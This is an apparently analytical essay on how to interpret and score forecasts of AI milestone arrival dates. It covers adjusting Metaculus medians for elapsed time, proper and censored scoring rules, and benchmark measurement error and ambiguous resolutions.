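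It is better to test the probability of arrival by a fixed date, D. If the milestone has not arrived by t, waiting alone changes that probability from F(D) to (F(D) − F(t))/(1 − F(t)). But the probability is a martingale, meaning its expected change is zero, so the test needs no correction for waiting if the sample includes the milestones that arrived. Forecasters who want others to be able to check their revisions should therefore publish probabilities for several fixed dates, such as the ends of 2028, 2030 and 2035, alongside the median.

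### The "weakly general" AI question

The question, which Metaculus user Anthony opened in January 2020, asks when a single system will first meet a list of criteria that includes solving the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college admissions test. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, published after the release of GPT-4 in 2023, the forecast was 2050 in early 2020, October 2042 about a year before the article, and January 2026 when the article appeared. With a constant hazard, waiting alone would have moved the forecast about three years later over this period, but it moved about 24 years earlier. New participants may account for some of that change, as the number of forecasters grew from about 20 to 747.

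Since then the changes have been smaller, and the waiting effect matters much more. In December 2024, Metaculus had a median of 11 December 2026, with a lower quartile of 10 September 2025 and an upper quartile of 5 October 2029. By late October 2025 the median had moved ten months later, to 17 October 2027, which looks like a turn toward pessimism.

To estimate how far waiting alone would have moved the median, we have to guess how the probability was spread between the quartiles. One option is to spread it evenly over the days in each interval. By 29 October 2025, 49 of the 457 days between the lower quartile and the median had passed, so F(t) was 0.25 + 0.25 × 49/457, or 0.277. The new median should be the date where the original F was (1 + 0.277)/2, or 0.638. That date is 3 July 2028, 55 percent of the way from the old median to the upper quartile.

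Assuming a constant hazard within each interval instead puts more of the probability near the start of the interval and gives 16 April 2028. Under either assumption, the reported median was six to nine months earlier than it would have been with no news.

The table shows the same calculation for five later forecasts, always starting from the December 2024 distribution. The calculations for July and August 2025 use an assumed date in the middle of the month.

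| Date of forecast | Reported median | Waiting alone, constant hazard | Waiting alone, even spread | Reported median is earlier by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | Nov 2027 | Jan 2028 | 6–9 months |
| August 2025 | 19 Apr 2027 | Dec 2027 | Mar 2028 | 8–11 months |
| 29 October 2025 | 17 Oct 2027 | Apr 2028 | Jul 2028 | 6–9 months |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 Jun 2028 | Feb 2029 | Mar 2029 | 8–9 months |
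| 26 July 2026 | 3 Sep 2027 | Apr 2029 | May 2029 | 19–20 months |

Between December 2024 and July 2026, the median moved just under nine months later. The passage of time alone would have moved it about 28 months later, so other changes to the forecast moved it more than a year and a half earlier.

The date of the last forecast is a little uncertain. A copy of the Metaculus page attributed to late October 2026 has exactly the same median and quartiles as the July copy. A live forecast by about 1,800 people is unlikely to go three months without changing by even a day, so the figures probably date from July, when the lower quartile was still in the future. If they were still current in late October, waiting alone would have put the median in August 2029, and the difference would be about 23 months.

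More seriously, some of this difference may not be news. If nobody had changed their forecast after December 2024, the median would still have been 11 December 2026 in July 2026. The calculation would then have produced about 28 months of "good news", although nobody had learned anything. Metaculus keeps old forecasts without adjusting them for the passing of time. The December 2024 distribution even had 0.4 percent of its probability on dates before 27 March 2020.

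The August 2025 distribution gave a 25 percent chance of arrival by 9 January 2026, less than five months away. With so much probability on the near future, the passage of time alone should have moved the median about eight to ten months later by late October, but it moved only six. Forecasters may have received good news that autumn, but it seems more likely that many hadn't revised dates that were about to pass.

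On 20 June 2026 the Metaculus median was 23 June 2028, and over the next five weeks it moved almost ten months earlier. Neglect can't explain this, because waiting can only move the date later. People must have changed their forecasts, or new people must have joined with earlier ones.

Some of the likely reasons were months old by then. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode recorded on 3 July, Wiblin (2026) points to the rapid growth of AI companies' revenue and to useful AI agents arriving about a year before he expected. He says his own timelines had shortened by about a year. The agents had impressed programmers since December 2025. People update at different times, so the crowd median may have jumped because enough forecasters had caught up.

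A simpler method is to track the probability of arrival by a fixed date. In December 2024 the crowd gave a 75 percent chance of arrival by 5 October 2029. If the crowd had updated only on the milestone not having arrived, that probability would have fallen to about 56 percent by 26 July 2026. The crowd's upper quartile on that day was 1 November 2029, which implies a probability of about 74 percent for 5 October 2029. The median had slipped by nine months, but the probability for October 2029 had hardly changed, so someone planning around that probability had no reason to relax.

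Commentators seldom make this adjustment. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026) discusses Metaculus's separate question about a stronger form of general AI. The median forecast moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 by January 2026. Wiblin treats this as a fair reflection of growing pessimism in the industry, but part of the shift may simply reflect that about a year had passed without the milestone arriving.

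The share of those 28 months that came from waiting depends on the shape of the distribution. In late October 2025, the quartiles listed beside Anthony's question were October 2028 and June 2045, and the median was June 2033. A lognormal curve, which has a long tail of late dates, fits these three points well. It implies that a year without the milestone would move the median about 13 months later. A constant hazard between the quartiles gives 20 months, and an even spread of probability gives 24. If the distribution had a similar shape at the start of 2025, waiting accounts for nearly half of the delay and perhaps most of it. Wiblin also gives technical reasons for pessimism, such as the failure of reasoning models to become equally good at messier tasks. Those reasons may be sound, but they moved the forecast by much less than 28 months.

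## How can a whole sequence of forecasts be scored fairly?

A forecaster who updates a probability every week for a year makes 52 forecasts of one outcome. Scoring only the last one would reward waiting. Suppose a milestone has a constant hazard and a 50 percent chance of arriving within a year. A forecaster who reports 50 percent at the start has an expected Brier score of 0.25. If the milestone hasn't arrived after 11 months, the probability that it will arrive by the end of the year has fallen to 6 percent. Someone who makes their first forecast then, and reports 6 percent, has a much better expected score of 0.05 without knowing anything more about AI.

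Scoring only the first forecast removes the advantage of waiting, but also any incentive to update. Someone who learns in March that a laboratory has nearly succeeded could not improve their score by revising their forecast. Most forecasting sites therefore score all of a person's forecasts and average the results over time.

### Averaging over the life of a question

Metaculus weights each forecast by how long it stood. In its example, a yes-or-no question stays open for five days and resolves "yes". Each forecast scores 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so a forecast of 50 percent scores 0 and a perfect one 100.

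| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing forecast | none | 40% | 70% | 70% | 80% | |
| Score | 0 | −32 | +49 | +49 | +68 | +27 |

The forecaster did nothing on day 4, so the forecast from day 3 still counted. Day 1 counts as zero, so anyone who expects to beat a coin toss gains by starting early. *Coverage* is the share of a question's life during which the forecaster had an active forecast, here 80 percent. It measures participation, not skill, since someone who enters 50 percent on the first day and never returns has full coverage.

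Metaculus once added a 50 percent bonus for a forecaster's final prediction. Metaculus dropped it, partly to encourage accuracy over a question's whole life.

### When a "yes" ends the question early

When a deadline question resolves "yes" early, averaging the scores over only the days before resolution rewards dishonest forecasts, as *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) proves.

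In their example, a question has a 10 percent chance of resolving "yes" after two weeks. Otherwise it resolves "no" after a year, and from the third week onward everyone knows that it will. An honest forecaster reports 10 percent for two weeks and then zero. But those two weeks make up the whole score after a "yes" and only 2/52 of it after a "no". A forecaster who reports p for the first two weeks has an expected Brier score of

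0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p².

This is lowest when p is 74 percent. The remedy is to fix every day's weight in advance. The first two weeks then count for 2/52 of the score whatever happens, and the expected score becomes

(2/52) × [0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × p²],

which is lowest at 10 percent. Lower scores are better in the table.

| Report in the first two weeks | Average until resolution | Weights fixed in advance |
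|---|---|---|
| 10% (honest) | 0.081 | 0.003 |
| 74% | 0.026 | 0.019 |

The incentive can be stronger still. If the belief is q and the early period is a share w of the question's scheduled life, the best dishonest report is q/(q + (1 − q)w). Someone who sees a 1 percent chance of a "yes" on the first day of a two-year question, and none afterward, should report 88 percent that day. (Sempere and Lawsen print 99.86 percent for this case because they entered 1 instead of 0.01.)

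With fixed weights, the days after an early "yes" all get a score of zero. Any other number would also give forecasters a reason to report honestly, as long as their reports can't affect it. Metaculus, which calls this "score truncation", gives an example in which a worker has a 20 percent chance of losing their job this week and a small chance of losing it at the end of the year. Without truncation, honest forecasts have an expected score of +36, and falsely reporting 99 percent in the first week raises it to +68. With truncation, honest forecasts have an expected score of +56, and the false report lowers it to +48.

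In 2021, Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell, two other forecasting sites, still averaged scores only until a question resolved. The company behind Good Judgment Open told Sempere and Lawsen that it had pointed out the flaw during the tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community, but that other participants had voted against correcting it. The flaw could help explain why Augenblick and Rabin found too much movement in that tournament's forecasts, since inflated early probabilities have to come down later.

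Under truncation, the AI milestones that surprised everyone by coming early contribute least to a forecaster's record. If a question is due to run for 20 years and the milestone arrives after two, the forecasts made before it arrived get only a tenth of the weight. Asking several questions with shorter deadlines would reduce the problem.

Fixed weights also can't help if forecasters prefer earlier rewards. A forecaster on CSET-Foretell explained a high probability for an antitrust lawsuit by noting that a "yes" would earn many points soon, while a "no" was years away, and added, "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then." *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) shows that this preference distorts any proper score that forecasters receive when the event happens. Suppose a forecaster thinks a milestone is equally likely at any time in the next ten years,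 and values a reward 10 percent less for each year of delay. By the paper's formula for the CRPS, the forecaster does best by reporting a median of 3.7 years instead of 5.

Hoga and Lehmann found strong evidence of such distortion in data from a forecasting tournament, and concluded that existing forecasts probably overstate the chance of early arrival. They see no easy solution. In a prediction market, a trader can at least take a profit before the outcome is known. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a bet on the climate in 2121 that someone buys for 50 cents and sells for 80 after ten years of warming. But this works only if information arrives gradually rather than nearly all at the end.

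### Scoring arrival dates before the milestone arrives

An evaluator may need to score a forecast of an arrival date before the milestone arrives, and should choose the evaluation date, c, in advance. If the milestone hasn't arrived by c, its arrival date, T, is censored, meaning we know only that T is later than c.

The log score is then

ln f(T) if the milestone arrived by c, and ln(1 − F(c)) if it did not,

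where f is the forecast's probability density and F(c) is the probability it gave to arrival by c. So a milestone that hasn't arrived gets the same score as a yes-or-no question about whether it would arrive after c. Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks*, prove that this score is proper, provided that the cut-off date carries no hidden information about the arrival date.

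For an arrival date, the CRPS adds up the Brier scores for the question "Will it have arrived by t?" over every deadline t. With an evaluation date, it includes only the deadlines up to c:

∫₀ᶜ (F(t) − 1{t ≥ T})² dt.

*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) derives this version and shows that it is proper. The integral has to stop at c even if the milestone has arrived, and even though we then know the outcomes for later deadlines too (a milestone that arrives in 2027 has also arrived "by 2040"). *Countdown Regression* (Avati and colleagues, 2018) counts those later deadlines for events that have happened, and describes the resulting score as proper.

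Rindt and colleagues showed that if deadlines after the cut-off date c count only when the milestone is reached by c, a forecaster can improve the expected score by claiming that the milestone is certain to be reached by then. In one of their examples the true distribution scored 3.9 and a false one 1.6, where lower is better. Averaging only until resolution has the same fault, because it also makes the weight of a forecast depend on the outcome. Counting only deadlines up to c, whatever the outcome, avoids this. It also keeps the score finite for forecasters who think the milestone may never arrive. Without a cut-off, any probability of "never" would give them an infinite penalty if it did arrive.

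Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, predict when the same milestone will arrive, and the evaluation date is five years away. Ana thinks the milestone is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years. Ben gives it a 10 percent chance of arriving in the first three years, 80 percent in the next two, and 10 percent later. He spreads the probability evenly within each of the first two periods.

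| What happens | Ana's log score | Ben's log score | Ana's CRPS | Ben's CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives after 4 years | −2.30 | −0.92 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Arrives after 2.9 years | −2.30 | −3.40 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Has not arrived after 5 years | −0.69 | −2.30 | 0.42 | 0.62 |

Higher log scores and lower CRPS values are better. If the milestone arrives after four years, Ben scores better on both measures because his forecast was more precise. If it hasn't arrived after five, Ana scores better on both because she gave a 50 percent chance that it would come later, while Ben gave only 10 percent. The two forecasters can be compared within a row, but log scores shouldn't be compared between rows because some are logarithms of densities and others are logarithms of probabilities.

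Forecasters' rankings by provisional score can reverse. After three years without the milestone, Ben would be ahead, with a log score of −0.11 to Ana's −0.36, because he had put less probability on those years, but two years later Ana would lead. A provisional score measures only how well a forecaster distributed probability up to the evaluation date and how much they left for later. Someone who said "never" has a perfect score until the milestone arrives, so averaging only over open milestones favors people who expect slow progress.

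No score can distinguish between two forecasts that agree up to c. A third forecaster who agreed with Ana about the first five years, but expected the milestone in the 2060s if it took longer, would get the same score as Ana. As Jonkers and colleagues point out, a claim about five-year risk is still an extrapolation if the data stop after two years.

Filling in the missing part from the forecast itself doesn't help. In one of Jonkers and colleagues' simulations, several scores that did so ranked the true distribution below all four forecasts designed to exploit them. Another approach, which Witkowski et al. propose in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, is to score forecasts immediately against a stand-in for the outcome. They found this competitive with ordinary proper scores when there were few questions. But if the stand-in is the crowd's current opinion, the score won't detect an error that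 everyone shares.

### Near misses and overconfidence

The log score and the CRPS rank Ana and Ben differently when the milestone arrives after 2.9 years. Ben expected it between years three and five, so it came about five weeks before his main range. The CRPS rewards him for being close, but the log score uses only his density at 2.9 years, which was a third of Ana's.

A *local* score depends only on the probability or density a forecast gave to the actual outcome. According to *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020), the log score is essentially the only smooth, proper and local score for continuous outcomes such as dates. One argument for locality is that forecasters shouldn't gain or lose because of the probability they gave to things that didn't happen. An argument against it is that someone planning for an AI milestone would rather have a forecast five weeks off than one ten years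 off. Metaculus surveyed its users when it redesigned its scores, found them fairly evenly split, and kept the log score.

The log score also penalizes overconfidence more heavily than the CRPS does. In an analysis of 88 resolved AI questions with numeric or date answers, Metaculus compared its crowd median with a second forecast that gave more weight to successful forecasters and pushed the result toward extremes. The two had similar CRPS values (0.096 for the median and 0.103 for the adjusted forecast), but the median did better on the log score. One of the researchers attributed this mainly to overconfidence. The median was already overconfident on some questions, and pushing it further toward extremes made the worst log scores worse.

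For a small set of AI milestones, the CRPS is probably the better main score, because one badly missed date can dominate an average log score. But the CRPS is measured in years, so milestones with long evaluation periods count more in an average. Dividing each score by the length of its evaluation period avoids this. The log score still helps detect forecasters who rule out dates too confidently.

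### Comparing forecasters with each other

A forecaster's raw average score depends on which questions they answer. If their average Brier score is 0.16, answering any question with a true probability between 20 and 80 percent will make that average worse in expectation, even if they know the probability exactly. Sempere and Lawsen point out that such a forecaster does best by skipping hard questions.

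A *peer score* adjusts for difficulty by subtracting other people's scores on the same question. On Metaculus, it is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's. If three people give 80, 60 and 40 percent and the answer is "yes", their peer scores are +49, +6 and −55, which add up to zero. Forecasters can't change other people's scores, so they still get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

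Forecasters can still benefit from copying the crowd. Sempere and Lawsen prove that someone who enters the average of everyone's forecasts will do at least as well on the Brier score as those people do on average, whatever the outcome. Metaculus therefore hides the crowd's forecast at first on many tournament questions.

Prizes for the top few places can reward forecasters for misreporting their probabilities, even under a proper score. In a simulated five-question tournament with about 30 players, Sempere and Lawsen found that a forecaster who knew the true distributions reached the top three 13.5 percent of the time by reporting them and 17.3 percent by distorting two of them. Luck is a problem even in longer contests. According to *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), a forecaster whose probabilities are 10 percentage points off has a 16 percent chance of beating a perfect forecaster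 over 100 questions and a 2 percent chance over 400. Few people have forecast close to 100 separate AI milestones.

An evaluator can also compare forecasters with a simple benchmark path. For a deadline question, the path might start at the crowd's first forecast and decline as the deadline approaches, assuming a constant hazard. In Sempere and Lawsen's example, a question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, the path starts at 66 percent with 182 days left and falls to 42 percent halfway through. A forecaster who beats this path has added something beyond the first forecast and the passage of time, which may not be true of one who only beats a constant forecast of 50 percent.

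### People who join late or update rarely

Suppose two people both give 75 percent to an event that happens, one for two days and the other only for the last day. *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts* (Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann, 2020) points out that averaging each person's daily scores over only the days they had a forecast gives both the same result, although the first person's task was harder.

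They propose counting every missing day as the worst possible forecast and giving later days more weight. This strongly encourages people to start early, but it scores a missing day worse than an honest forecast of 50 percent. The weights also depend on the day the question ends, so on a question that can resolve early, the score has the same flaw as averaging only until resolution.

Counting missing days as zero on a peer score is gentler, because it treats latecomers as average for the days they missed, but it also pulls good forecasters who join late toward the average. Metaculus considered dividing by coverage instead. For example, a forecaster who scored +20 on each of 40 questions might join another halfway through and again be 20 points better than others from then on. They would get +10 for that question, which would lower their plain average to 19.8, while an average weighted by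 coverage would stay at 20.

People who update rarely can lose points merely because time passes. If a milestone starts with a 50 percent chance of arriving within a year and doesn't arrive, someone who never changes that forecast has an average Brier score of 0.25, compared with 0.10 for someone who lowers it along the constant-hazard path. Metaculus has suggested ranking people by their forecast at a single preset moment, such as a tenth of the way through a question's life. For arrival-date forecasts, the evaluator can instead remove the dates that have passed and scale up the remaining probabilities before scoring, so that no one loses points just because time has passed. Forecasters should know this rule beforehand.

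### Accurate forecasts and good revisions

An accurate forecaster can still revise badly. Suppose a set of AI contests will all take place in December. All year, the evidence supports a 90 percent chance of success for half of them and a 10 percent chance for the other half. One forecaster ignores the evidence and reports 50 percent for every contest. Another knows the right probabilities but reports them 5 points too high one week and 5 points too low the next.

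| Forecaster | Expected Brier score | Revisions before December |
|---|---|---|
| Always reports 50% | 0.25 | None |
| Alternates around the right probability | 0.0925 | 10 points every week, always reversing the last |
| Always reports the right probability | 0.09 | None |

The first forecaster passes a test of weak efficiency because nothing in their past forecasts predicts the outcome, while the second fails badly because anyone can predict next week's revision. Yet the second forecaster's probabilities are much more useful, and almost as accurate as possible.

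We can also use the Brier score to judge revisions. If a forecaster moves from p to p′ and p′ is right, the expected improvement in the score is (p′ − p)², so moving from 30 to 50 percent should improve it by 0.04 on average. If the average improvement is smaller than the average squared revision, the forecaster is revising too far or adding noise, and if it is larger, the forecaster is revising too little. The alternating forecaster's revisions should each improve the score by 0.01, but on average they don't improve it at all, because the old and new forecasts are equally far from the truth. Like Augenblick and Rabin's test of movement, this comparison needs many milestones.

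## What if nobody can say exactly when, or whether, the milestone was reached?

Every score described so far compares a forecast with an outcome. For AI milestones, the outcome may be a number that someone later corrects, a test that nobody finished, or a ruling that people dispute. Evaluators can still score such forecasts, but they need to decide beforehand which observation will count, and forecasters need to allow for the chance that that observation will be wrong.

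### Wrong and incomplete scores

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast several measures of AI for the end of 2025. One was the best score on OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document. The research group Epoch AI first gave the final score as 66.3 percent, then changed it to 72.6, so the median forecast of 60 was off by 12.6 points instead of 6.3. On Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?*, 12 people together forecast 71.9 percent. Their error was 5.6 points under the first score, close to the survey's, but only 0.7 under the revised one.

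An update to OSWorld in July 2025 also altered most of its tasks, and a tenth of them rely on live web data, so the December score was partly for a different test.

For FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, the starting and final scores came from different evaluators. The survey's starting score of about 24 percent was OpenAI's own result for its model o3. The final score of 40.7 percent came from Epoch AI, whose best score for o3 was 18.7 percent. Progress over the year was therefore about 17 or 22 percentage points, depending on which starting score one uses.

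RE-Bench consists of seven machine-learning problems, scored so that 0 is the starting code and 1 matches human experts. The survey's final figure of 1.13 was for Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of them. Given the highest possible score on each problem, Gemini's average over all seven could have been anywhere from 0.81 to 1.53. The extremes are unlikely, but that span overlaps four of the six ranges of possible results in Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved*, a prediction market on the "original 7" tasks. Using whatever figure AI Digest reported avoided a dispute over how to resolve the market.

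Epoch AI adds that two newer models might have beaten Gemini if anyone had tested them. Gaps in testing can only make a record too low and the date it passed a threshold too late. Such gaps are common. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may measure a model long after its release or skip it entirely.

### A new measuring instrument

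METR estimates each model's *time horizon*, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half of the time. In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced version 1.0 of these estimates with version 1.1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, and re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models.

| Model | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
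| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Suppose a forecaster had predicted when a model would first reach a horizon of three hours. Under version 1.0 the answer was November 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 came out. Under version 1.1 it was August 2025, with GPT-5. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that fixing a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. A 20 percent cut would lower GPT-5's horizon to 171 minutes and return the milestone to November.

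Questions about how fast time horizons grow may be safer than questions about how long they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every 131 days, METR's estimate for models since 2023, a factor of 2.3 equals about five months of growth. But the growth rate also depends on which tasks are in the test, since METR's estimate of the doubling time was 165 days under version 1.0.

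Measurement gets harder as models approach the limit of a test. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A question about reaching 24 hours would have resolved "no" on the point estimate, even though 24 hours is well within the interval. METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even so, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

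### Abilities that outsiders can't see

A company may reach a milestone months before it tells anyone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone looking only at public models could believe that the pace of progress had stayed the same apart from one jump, but couldn't believe this after including Anthropic's internal models. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that Anthropic appears to have already crossed the threshold its own safety policy calls "dramatic acceleration". Outsiders can't fully check this. Anthropic let METR study internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

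The wording of a question can settle which date counts. Metaculus's question about "weakly general" AI asks when someone will have devised, tested and publicly announced the system, so a system kept secret doesn't count until it's announced. This makes the question easier to resolve, but less useful to anyone who worries about what companies do with their internal models. It would be better to ask separately when the system first existed and when the public learned of it, although the first answer might take years to emerge.

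### Criteria that stop fitting

Sometimes the measure that people were forecasting is discontinued. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' persuasion risk, and the median forecaster gave this a 40 percent chance. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk framework, so the question had no answer.

Leaving out such a question seems harmless, but it isn't if the chance of cancellation depends on the outcome. The best report is then the probability of "yes" given that the question survives. Suppose a forecaster sees a 40 percent chance that a risk is rising, and thinks a company would drop the category half of the time if it were rising and a tenth of the time if it weren't. They should report

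0.4 × 0.5 / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 27 percent.

OpenAI may well have had other reasons. The forecaster's incentive depends only on what they expect companies to do.

The criteria for the "weakly general" question, by contrast, have become dated. The system must pass a Turing test of the kind used for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest that no longer takes place. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), had a median of July 2031 and resolved "Ambiguous". The system must also do well on the SAT's mathematics section with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data, but companies rarely reveal exactly what is in their training data. The other two criteria are passing a test of common-sense language understanding and learning the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

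According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick counted three of these four criteria as met by February 2026, with only the Atari game left. But he credited them to three different models, GPT-4.5, GPT-3 and GPT-4, and the question requires a single system. Readers could agree with Mollick if they go by the spirit of the question, but a literal reading could support the view that no model has verifiably met even the SAT condition.

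A milestone can also be half finished. One of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, concerns quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. A solution must prove both that the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions and that it has a "mass gap", meaning its lightest particle has a mass above zero. A proof of the first part alone is only half a solution. A forecasting question like Manifold's, on whether an open Millennium Prize problem will be "solved" in 2026 with some AI assistance, needs a rule for that case.

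The State of AI Report grades its yearly predictions as hits, partial hits or misses. An evaluator could similarly count half a solution as 0.5 in the Brier score. Forecasters would then do best by reporting the expected grade. If they saw a 20 percent chance of a full solution and a 30 percent chance of half of one, they should report 35 percent. But someone certain of half a solution and someone who thinks a full solution is a coin toss would both report 50 percent. Asking about each half separately would distinguish these two forecasts.

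### A quarter of the probability in the past

A copy of Metaculus's "weakly general" forecast is attributed to late October 2026. If that date is right, the forecast's lower quartile, 23 September, had already passed, so slightly more than a quarter of the probability was on past dates. That probability was either out of date or came from forecasters who thought the system already existed and were waiting for a ruling.

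If the probability on past dates is stale, readers should remove it and scale up the rest. This moves the median from September 2027 to about November 2028, assuming probability is spread evenly between the quartiles. But if forecasters deliberately chose those past dates, the median should stay at September 2027.

Stale forecasts are the likelier explanation. The question already had 1,663 forecasters in July 2025 and about 1,800 in the 2026 copy, so roughly nine in ten had joined more than a year earlier. Metaculus gives newer forecasts more weight, but the old ones still count. In August 2025 the lower quartile on Metaculus was 9 January 2026, and that date also passed without a ruling. Doubt about resolution probably plays some part, since people like Mollick were saying publicly that the criteria were nearly met. Forecasts made after 23 September would show how much that doubt matters,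 because nobody who updated after that date would put much probability before it by accident.

The copy probably dates from July, however, when the lower quartile was still two months away, so there may be nothing to explain.

### Naming the data release in advance

Economists face a milder version of these problems. Hoga and Dimitriadis (2021), in *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error*, explain that US growth figures change repeatedly because tax return data arrive slowly and some of the underlying census data come only every five years. When the BEA lowered its estimate of 2025 growth from 2.2 to 2.1 percent, the Philadelphia panel's forecast of 2.2 from late 2024 went from exactly right to slightly too high. Economists should therefore choose which release of the figures, or *vintage*, to use before they compare forecasts, so that they can't pick the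 one that favors their preferred forecaster.

A question about an AI benchmark can do the same by naming the leaderboard, the version of the test and the day someone will read off the score. It also needs a rule for what happens if the test changes. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* uses the latest official scores at the end of the year, but if their meaning changes, the person resolving the question may adjust them or declare the result ambiguous. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* switches to a new METR test only if it is a "clear successor" whose tasks are about as difficult as the old test's tasks of the same length. METR's addition of more open-ended tasks in November 2026 will make that rule hard to apply, because an open-ended task may be harder for AI than a well-defined one that takes people just as long.

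Scoring forecasts against an early data release settles arguments sooner, but early releases usually contain more error. Hoga and Dimitriadis found that later releases gave clearer evidence that forecasts made one quarter ahead beat those made two or four quarters ahead. For an AI benchmark, a reasonable compromise is to score forecasts a month after the target date and publish a second score a year later, with both dates fixed in advance.

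### What measurement error does to the tests

A comparison of forecasts can still be fair when the outcome is measured with error. If the errors average zero given everything the forecasters knew, they add the same amount to every forecast's expected squared error. Hoga and Dimitriadis prove that such errors leave comparisons fair only under scores that, like squared error, reward forecasts of the expected value, which excludes comparisons of medians and other percentiles.

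Suppose a benchmark record has a 60 percent chance of staying at 60 points and a 40 percent chance of rising to 80. One forecaster reports the median, 60, and another reports 64. The evaluator's measurement may be exact, or it may be 10 points too high or too low with equal probability. The expected errors are as follows.

| Forecast | Exact measurement | Measurement off by 10 points |
|---|---|---|
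| 60, absolute error | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| 64, absolute error | 8.8 | 12.4 |
| 60, squared error | 160 | 260 |
| 64, squared error | 112 | 212 |

Under absolute error, 60 scores better when the measurement is exact, but 64 scores better when it is noisy. Under squared error, 64 scores better by 48 points in both cases. This is awkward for AI milestones because forecasters mostly publish medians and ranges. The simplest solution is to ask them to forecast the published number, including its possible errors. They should then give a wider range than they would for the true score.

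Squared error has this protection only if measurement errors average zero, and in AI they often don't. When evaluators skip some models, the published record tends to be too low, which makes forecasters who expected slow progress look better than they should.

Regressing each revision on the previous one doesn't require knowing the outcome, but it is still affected by changes in how progress is measured. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the switch to version 1.1 of METR's test as one reason for its earlier dates. Revisions like these partly reflect changes in the test rather than in AI, and many forecasters are likely to make them at once.

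### Forecasting the ruling

A forecaster who earns points according to an official ruling should forecast the ruling, which may differ from what happened. Let p be the probability that the milestone arrives by the deadline, a the chance of a "yes" ruling if it does, and b the chance of a "yes" ruling if it doesn't. The best report is

r = p·a + (1 − p)·b.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the milestone will be reached (p), an 80 percent chance of a yes ruling if it is (a), and a 5 percent chance of a yes ruling if it isn't (b). The forecast of a yes ruling (r) is then pa + (1 − p)b = 0.48 + 0.02, or 50 percent. Someone who reads this as the chance of the milestone itself will be too pessimistic. They can recover the forecaster's 60 percent by calculating p = (r − b)/(a − b) = 0.45/0.75. If everyone learns that the milestone has been reached, the forecast should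 rise only to 80 percent until the ruling.

Doubtful rulings can also make good forecasters look overconfident. Suppose forecasters report p instead of r and are perfectly calibrated about the milestones. With the same values of a and b, their 20 percent forecasts will get "yes" rulings 20 percent of the time, but their 90 percent forecasts will get "yes" rulings only 72.5 percent of the time. Each additional percentage point in the forecast raises the rate of "yes" rulings by only 0.75 percentage points.

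An evaluator who knows a and b can correct for this by counting a "yes" ruling as (1 − b)/(a − b) and a "no" as −b/(a − b), which here are 1.27 and −0.07. Although these values fall outside the range from 0 to 1, they average out to the true probability of the milestone, so the Brier score again ranks forecasts fairly on average. But nobody knows a and b for a new kind of milestone, so it is more practical to ask forecasters for both the chance of the milestone and the chance of a "yes" ruling. Evaluators can score the second, and readers can compare the two to see how much of the doubt concerns the ruling.

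### Arrival between two dates

Evaluators often know only that a milestone arrived between two tests, such as one that a model failed in March and one that its successor passed in September. The log score can handle this by taking the log of the probability that the forecast gave to the whole interval, ln(F(v) − F(u)), where u is the date of the last failed test and v is the date of the first successful one.

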